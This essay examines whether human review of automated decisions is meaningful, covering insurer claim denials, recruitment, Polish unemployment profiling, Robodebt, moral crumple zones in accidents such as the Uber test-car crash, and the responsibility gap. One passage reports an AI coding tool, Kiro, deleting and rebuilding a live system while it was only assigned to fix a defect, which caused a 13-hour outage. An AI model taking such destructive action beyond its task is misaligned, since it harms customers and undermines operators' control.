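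Using professionals makes an experiment only partly realistic. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had relevant jobs, but they were paid an average of about five euros to choose people who would add up numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A loan officer who expects an auditor to read her file might check more carefully, or might stick to the system's answer because it is easier to defend.

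*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation in a random selection of real cases before deciding whether to release the defendant. Earlier studies of how such scores affect judges had relied on observational data or hypothetical cases. Comparing the cases with and without scores shows how the scores changed the judge's decisions, but it is harder to tell which decisions were mistakes, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released.

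## What happens to human review in working organisations?

In several organisations that regulators, courts and journalists have examined, human reviewers came to approve the system's output quickly, most often when the output was a refusal. Two studies of routine child protection and bail decisions found that some people used their discretion well. This evidence does not show how common cursory review is, because outsiders usually investigate an organisation after complaints, and an office whose reviewers quietly correct errors gives them no reason to investigate.

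### Recruitment in the UK

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concludes that many employers who use automated recruitment tools are probably making solely automated decisions. The regulator spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

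In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Reading them all at four minutes each would take one person nearly 18 working weeks. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a tension between hiring efficiently and involving a human in every decision. This tension was most noticeable when employers rejected people. Many employers did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not set up the legal safeguards for such decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

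The employers who spoke to the ICO volunteered, and the ICO did not audit or investigate them. It did not report how many fell short or study outcomes, so its findings don't show whether good applicants lost out. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most, which would make the findings more worrying. But the ICO was interested in employers that automate, so "many" of this group may be a small share of all employers. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that it wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and that they have committed to acting on its recommendations.

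The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The survey came from Zinc, which sells background checks. Respondents may have counted simple filters, such as a question about the right to work in the UK.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. They relied on internal documents and on interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous.

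Cigna's PxDx system compares each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company will pay. If the two do not match, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

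Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they never stop anyone from getting care. It also denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

The speed at which the doctors worked, as recorded in the documents, is strong evidence that they did not read the files, but the documents do not show how many of the denials were wrong. One wrong denial was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient, himself a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency that the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

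Patients have sued Cigna in California. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds but takes it from ProPublica, so the complaint is not independent confirmation. In its reply, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The court has dismissed some of the claims. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

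### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. The patients are in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older Americans. They and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for nursing care they still needed. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company says that the tool helps staff and families plan care and that only medical directors decide on coverage.

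News reports often repeat the complaint's statement that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The complaint also puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

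Better data exist on requests for admission to nursing facilities, which the inspector general of the US health department examined in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). PALTmed (2026) summarises the figures for June 2024 from 19 insurers, which covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their care providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all denials. Some reversals may have followed new medical documents, so they do not all show that the first reviewer misread the file. The figures also cover admissions, whereas the lawsuit is about stays that ended too soon, and they do not separate decisions that involved an algorithm from the rest.

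In February 2025 a judge allowed two of the claims against UnitedHealth to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed its nH Predict tool to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, and what its internal AI Review Board did, but not the source code. The order leaves for later whether the tool decided anyone's coverage.

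The case was still at this stage in September 2026. At a hearing on 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The company's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) denies any liability. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a trial-ready date of December 2027, but the parties have since had to propose new dates.

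### Unemployment profiling in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks had the final say, but they changed the computer's result in just under 1% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a researcher who studied the system. The figure comes from early statistics, so it may not hold for the whole time the system was in use.

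The system used 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from an interview on a computer. About 30% of people were placed in the third group, for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little. The article *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that people could not appeal against the result. Therefore, only the clerk could correct a wrong profile before it took effect.

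Poland's state auditors found the system ineffective. They also found it potentially discriminatory, because it scored women differently from men and was more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in the third group. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 on the narrower ground that parliament had to specify in statute which data it could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

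### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, removed most of the human checking. Officials had previously investigated mismatches between people's tax records and the income they had reported, for instance by asking employers for payslips. According to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, the scheme instead divided a person's yearly income by 26 to get a fortnightly average and automatically raised a debt if that average did not match what the person had reported.

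Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Spread over the whole year, his A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. An official with his payslips could have seen the mistake in a minute.

The evidence on Robodebt is stronger than in the other cases because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. The Commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government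 did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

The Commission also described the automation as "extremely rigid" because the software could take only predefined actions on the data it received (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, a lawyer sums up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human would have helped only if they could reject averaging itself, because an official ordered to divide by 26 would have raised the same unlawful debts more slowly.

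### Two studies in which discretion helped

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff decide whether to send an investigator, and a tool shows them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. The researchers later used the county's records to work out what the scores should have been.

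After the county introduced the tool, the staff's decisions moved closer to its scores. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so a score that clashed with both stood out. In this study, "wrong" means different from what the tool would have calculated without the fault. The study therefore does not show that the staff could spot a child in danger whom the tool, working properly, would have rated as safe.

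In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reported a much less favourable result for American bail judges. They compared the judges' overrides with an algorithm's recommendations about which defendants to release before trial. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more defendants than others, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate what defendants detained by stricter judges would have done if released.

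About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests they did better because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. An average over all the judges would have hidden this group, and a court that abolished overrides to prevent bad decisions would also lose the better decisions these judges make.

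### Why reviewers stop reviewing

Careful review can cost more than the system saves. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its PxDx list, and it went on to do so. According to a company presentation reported by ProPublica, Cigna expected the change to produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and lower medical costs by about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, the change made financial sense only if nobody read the files.

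Managers also find speed easier to measure than accuracy. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, and one of them had denied 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor who took time to read a file would have lowered her count, and the scorecard did not credit her for avoiding mistakes.

A target can press staff to follow the system's answer. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict set a goal for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average stay, staff could still extend one patient's care, but only if others left early. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports that the complaint alleges the company disciplined and dismissed employees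 who departed from the projections. If that proves true, a medical director's formal power to decide would have meant little, because the people who prepared each case had strong reasons to agree with the tool.

Even without a target, disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. The benefits official who confirms 300 refusals a day has 90 seconds for each. Suppose 15 of the refusals are wrong, and her agency requires a five-minute written justification for each override but nothing for a confirmation. If she corrects all 15, the notes take 75 minutes, leaving 75 seconds for each file. The requirement has a sensible purpose, since most of the bail judges overrode badly and somebody should check overrides. But each error she corrects also leaves her less time to find others.

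Some reviewers never receive the information that would change their decision. Cigna's doctors reportedly had no patient file, and former doctors complained that the claims lacked details as basic as a patient's sex. In Poland, clerks asked an open question about the main obstacle to finding work but had to match the answer to one of 22 options, so a supervisor who later read the file would have seen the option instead of the original answer. In the nH Predict case, the complaint alleges that staff could not show the tool's reports to patients or their doctors, the people best able to find a mistake, because the reports were proprietary.

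Polish clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, but they also feared how their supervisors would react if somebody later questioned an override. A clerk who changes a profile may have to defend that decision alone, while one who accepts a wrong profile can blame the computer. The effect varied between offices, even though they all used the same software under the same law. In many offices staff in effect left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated its result as one part of a broader assessment.

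Finally, reviewers hear about few of their mistakes. In one document, Cigna predicted that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, a doctor who wrongly denied 1,000 claims would hear about at most 50 of them, and perhaps none if a colleague handled the appeals.

### What a low override rate can mean

The Polish clerks' override rate of 1 in 100 may mean that they were rubber-stamping, but a low rate can also mean that the system is nearly always right. The two invented agencies below have the same override rate.

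| Per 10,000 decisions | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers correct | 80 | 80 |
| Right outputs that reviewers change | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 1,940 |

Agency A's reviewers catch 80% of the errors and Agency B's catch 4%, but a regulator could not detect this difference from the override rates alone.

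Interpreting the override rate requires an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot correct more outputs than they override, so the share of errors they correct is at most the override rate divided by the system's error rate. If the Polish system misplaced 5% of people, clerks who changed 1% of results corrected at most a fifth of its errors, and if it misplaced 20%, at most a twentieth. AlgorithmWatch gives no error rate, but the auditors' criticism and the job centres' complaints make it hard to believe that the system was almost always right.

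Recorded overrides can also understate how much staff influence the outcome. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted results to suit the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk could influence the profile without overriding it by choosing among the 22 options with a particular group in mind.

An organisation can estimate its system's error rate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the system's output. Reversals on appeal are a poor substitute because the people who appeal are not typical. In a random sample of 300 files, Agency A should expect to find about three errors by its system and Agency B about 60. Even a sample this small would be enough to tell the two agencies apart, but Agency A would need a much larger one to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

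## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control. A benefits official who has 90 seconds to review each refusal could become one if a wrongly refused claimant died and reporters found the official's name on the letter. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that folds up in a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of "the nearest human operator".

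### How blame settles on the operator

Elish starts from a mismatch between control and responsibility. Engineers decide what an automated system can do and what its operator sees, managers decide on staffing and maintenance, and the software does most of the work. After an accident, however, press coverage and often legal proceedings focus on one person. The operator is the easiest to find, because she was there and could, at least in theory, have stepped in. "Human error" then usually refers to her error rather than the designer's, and the machine appears sound.

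Her best evidence that this is built into institutions comes from aviation. A US federal rule, unchanged for decades, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even though the autopilot controls it for most of the flight. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then becomes confused, no certified part has failed, so the failure is attributed to the pilot.

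People usually choose a scapegoat on purpose, to protect themselves or someone else. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, and Elish writes that an operator may come to absorb the blame "accidentally or intentionally". For example, a rule about pilots, a confusing display and a reporter in a hurry can together cause the operator to be blamed. Dismissing a dishonest manager may end scapegoating, but the next operator in a badly designed job will be just as exposed as the last one. A company that knows this can also exploit it by appointing a reviewer who cannot really review the decisions.

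Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not analyse legal liability. But she argues that these perceptions can enter official reports and the law, and may discourage people who believe they were at fault from using their legal rights.

Some failures produce no crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign of the malfunction, apart from patients who felt pain. She therefore expects crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. By that reasoning, the press is less likely to blame a benefits official, because wrong refusals are discovered slowly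 and one at a time, though the official's employer might still discipline her.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Crootof and colleagues stress that the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had misleading instruments, and Elish describes how much else had already gone wrong. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

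Managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times nevertheless ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems but also stated that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

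This case supports the claim that the operators had much less control than they appeared to. The claim about the press is less well supported, since it rests on a few headlines and a later documentary. One of the news stories Elish cites reported in its first paragraph that the operators could not tell what was happening in the reactor. She also writes that the accident profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that blaming the operators protected the technology.

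Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The other tried to push the nose down, which is the remedy for a stall, but the two control sticks moved independently and neither man could feel what the other was doing. The stall warning made matters worse because it stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

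The official French report blamed a combination of equipment, training and the crew's responses, while American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus, the manufacturer, had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this plane.

The concept is harder to apply to the pilots than to the nuclear operators. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and the plane was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Her argument about their preparation is stronger. Both had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses that pilots monitor more than they fly, and people lose skills they do not use. The airline and the manufacturer had more influence over this preparation than the pilots did.

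### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elish (2016) had posted a first version of her paper on moral crumple zones two years earlier, so she did not devise the concept to fit this crash.

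The table shows the last six seconds before the collision, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors first detect Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
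| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and with each new label it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software drove, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided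 the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

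The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cruise, a General Motors affiliate, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator. The division that ran the tests had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

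The NTSB does not assign blame, so a "probable cause" is not a verdict. But this one lists the operator first and the company second, and a journalist who reads only that sentence could easily conclude that the driver was at fault and Uber merely failed to stop her.

Only the driver, Vasquez, was convicted. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and returned the case for further review. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence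 becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation.

Elish wrote before the final report appeared, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or the car's tablet. The report strengthened the case against both the driver and the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and it closed its Arizona testing programme after the governor suspended its permission to test in the state (Fortune, 2019). The concept therefore describes the criminal outcome better than the effect on Uber's reputation. Even for the criminal outcome, we cannot tell whether the company was spared because of the driver's conduct, since Polk did not explain the decision.

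### A fair share or misplaced blame?

Since Vasquez was watching television, her case shows that an operator can be in a badly designed job and still deserve blame. The concept needs a test that tells the two apart, which the 2019 paper does not supply. One way to build it is to turn Crootof and colleagues' conditions for fair responsibility into three questions about the operator at the point when she could have prevented the harm:

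- Could she have known that something was going wrong, from the information and training she had?
- Could she have done something about it, with the authority and the controls she had?
- Did she have time to notice, decide and act?

The standard should be an ordinary trained person on an ordinary shift, because nobody stays fully alert for months. If the answer to any question is no, blaming the overseer is misplaced, unless she caused the obstacle herself. If all three answers are yes, she deserves a share of the blame. Asking the same questions about designers and managers then shows whether she is also being blamed for their share.

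| Person | Could they know? | Could they act? | Did they have time? | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Largely not, given the instruments | Yes, they controlled the pumps | Yes, but with wrong information | Mostly misplaced |
| Air France pilots | Partly, though the stall warning misled them | Yes, but with little practice | About four minutes | A share |
| Vasquez | Yes, if she had watched the road | Yes, with the brake and the wheel | Yes, but she gave it up | A substantial share |
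| Benefits official who sees only the score | No | Yes, on paper | 90 seconds | Misplaced |

Defenders of Vasquez could object that almost anyone would have stopped paying attention. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB states that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that the better a system works, the more likely its operator is to become complacent. This objection would largely excuse a driver whose mind wandered for three seconds while she faced the road, but it is much weaker for one who put on a television show before the trip, against a rule she had learned in training.

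Uber's managers do worse on the test than Vasquez does. They knew that pedestrians crossed in the middle of the road, since they trained drivers for it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. They could have kept a second operator in the car or checked the recordings regularly, and they had months to do it. Blaming Vasquez was fair, but punishing only her left out people who had more control and far more time to act.

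The test also helps avoid applying the concept too broadly. Elish suggests that drivers who ran into the back of Google's self-driving cars may have been crumple zones too, because the cars perhaps drove more cautiously than people expected. But a driver who follows another car can see it, keep a distance and brake, so most of that blame is probably fair.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. An engineer had assigned an AI coding tool, Kiro, to repair a defect, but it deleted and rebuilt the live system, disrupting a service for customers in mainland China for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because the engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Medsker and Virmani call the engineer a crumple zone and argue that no human could have prevented the failure. No one could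 have stopped it once the deletion began, but narrower permissions could have prevented it, as their own recommendations imply. The engineer deserves some blame if they chose the permissions and understood what the tool could do with them, but not if the company set the permissions or never explained the risk. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but it had never extended that rule to AI agents.

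### Whom people blame in experiments

If Elish is right, people should blame a machine less when a human shares control of it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested a similar prediction in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. Participants read about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine, and rated how much each was to blame for a pedestrian's death. In some stories both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by staying on a fatal course and the backup by failing to step in.

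When both drivers had erred, participants blamed the machine less if its partner was human. In the first study, of 786 participants, a machine that was the main driver received a blame score of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it had behaved identically. In the second study, it scored 60 with a human backup and 76 when it drove alone. Human main drivers scored about 17 points higher than machines in the first study and 13 higher in the second. The machine scores combined blame for the car and for the company that made it, so the manufacturer benefited too.

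People were not lenient towards machines in general. In other stories, where the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, a machine backup received about as much blame as a human one. Participants also rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference in blame. But that difference disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

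The Uber crash resembles the stories in which both drivers failed. Awad and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier crash, the first fatal one involving a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry, and a rumour quickly spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. Awad and colleagues infer that juries might be too lenient with manufacturers, and that national safety rules may therefore work better than lawsuits. This is plausible, but the participants read short invented stories, whereas a jury would hear weeks of evidence about the company.

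*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an anonymously submitted conference paper, reports a later experiment about hospitals instead of cars. In its scenario, an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In one version the nurse had to authorise each decision, in another she intervened only when necessary, and in the third she had no part once the system was running.

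The 260 participants in the first of the paper's two experiments hardly distinguished between a nurse in the loop and a nurse on the loop, a difference to which lawyers and engineers attach great importance. Ratings changed sharply only when the nurse had no part at all. If the finding holds outside hospitals, the public may blame a supervisor who only watches the refusal rate almost as much as an official who approves each refusal, even though the supervisor had much less chance of knowing about the error.

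The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied how well the hospital had designed the arrangement. In the good version, the system responded to the considerations that the people involved would think decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the design did not meet these requirements, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible. The increases for the IT staff and the board were statistically clear but modest, accounting for roughly 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings.

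Bad design therefore increased the blame on designers and managers without reducing the blame on the operator. This partly contradicts the idea that the operator shields everyone above her, since people were willing to blame the board once they learned what it had done wrong. In real accidents, though, the operator's conduct is often on video within days, while investigators may take a year or more to uncover the board's decisions. The result also suggests that proving a hospital bought a bad system may not clear the nurse who used it.

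### Harm to the worker apart from blame

Medsker and Virmani object that the concept covers only what happens after a failure. On most days, the people around an automated system prevent failures by correcting its mistakes, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. Its owners may then see less reason to pay or listen to those people, even a reviewer who catches 50 errors a month.

They describe two resulting harms. The first is to the worker's standing as someone who knows things, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice. When a worker flags an error, the organisation may treat her report as more data for the system rather than as a professional judgement. The second is moral injury, a term from trauma research for the damage people suffer when an institution makes them witness or take part in wrongs they cannot prevent.

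The criticism is fair, although Elish mentions new forms of harm to workers and asks how human-machine teams will affect people's value and potential. Medsker and Virmani identify harms that the three questions about blame do not cover, though they do not measure how common these harms are among reviewers. Suppose the benefits official reports every month that the claim form has nowhere to record a flood, gets no reply, and must keep confirming refusals that she suspects are wrong. She could suffer both harms even if no newspaper ever named her.

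## When is the overseer responsible, in morals and in law?

An overseer deserves blame for a wrong decision if they could have changed it and either knew it was wrong or could reasonably have found out. The law only partly follows this rule. The EU's AI Act imposes fines for poor oversight on organisations, but courts, professional bodies and prosecutors can hold an individual to account. In a negligence claim, the injured person often has to prove that an employee was at fault before the employer has to pay.

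### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. According to the philosopher Trystan Goetze's essay *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, a person must have been in control of the actions that caused the harm and in a position to know what they were doing. Under the second condition, ignorance is not always an excuse. An official who never opens a file, for example, could still have known what was in it.

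*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) divides control into two parts. The person must have the power to affect the outcome, and must be able to choose and carry out any available course of action. An official whose manager fires anyone who overrides the system has the power to override it, but it is doubtful that she is free to use that power.

Suppose a benefits official has two minutes for each case, which means 225 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Her screen shows a fraud score and two buttons, but not the reasons for the score. She confirms a refusal that turns out to be wrong.

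She had limited control, because the claimant would have been paid if she had pressed the other button. But she saw nothing that distinguished this claimant from a dishonest one with the same score, so she would have pressed "confirm" in either case. She could have spent ten minutes on this claim by taking about two seconds from each of the other 224. But she could not do that for every claim, and without the reasons for the scores she could not tell which claims needed it.

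The knowledge condition is more clearly not met, because she did not know the refusal was wrong and could not have found out from a number in two minutes. She therefore does not deserve blame for it. If the payroll records had been one click away and she had never looked at them, she would deserve some blame.

She knows that she is not really reviewing anything, yet her confirmation implies that somebody has. She may deserve blame for keeping quiet about that, though less if she has good reason to fear for her job, and none if she has reported it and her manager has told her to carry on.

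People can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is to blame for having decided to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, apply the same reasoning to pilots, who should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty. A pilot who skips the check can be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent. But he relies on engineers and inspectors for most of what he knows, and if they failed him, the responsibility passes to them. By this reasoning, the official should ask when she takes the job what information she will see and how long she will have to review each decision. Her employer and the system's designers should make those questions easy to answer.

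Overseers seem to feel the difference between a real choice and a nominal one. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash than participants who had one. These feelings do not settle who deserves blame, because careless people can also feel detached from what they have done. But an organisation that gives its reviewers no real choice may weaken the sense of responsibility that careful review depends on.

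### The responsibility gap

If the official is not to blame for the refusal, there may be nobody who is. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument for this possibility, describing harms that no person controlled enough to be responsible for.

Matthias argues that responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on who controls it. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, so the operator can predict what it will do and use it as she chooses. If she burns down her house with a normal candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because nobody expects a candle to explode.

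Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so its maker cannot read through its rules and correct a bad one. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings that the maker does not control. And if it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's staff gave no command that caused it. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either of them. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

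The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon that chooses its own targets kills people who are surrendering, the programmers may have warned of its limits, the commander may have been unable to foresee the attack, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow thought it wrong to wage war with such weapons because somebody must be answerable for the deaths.

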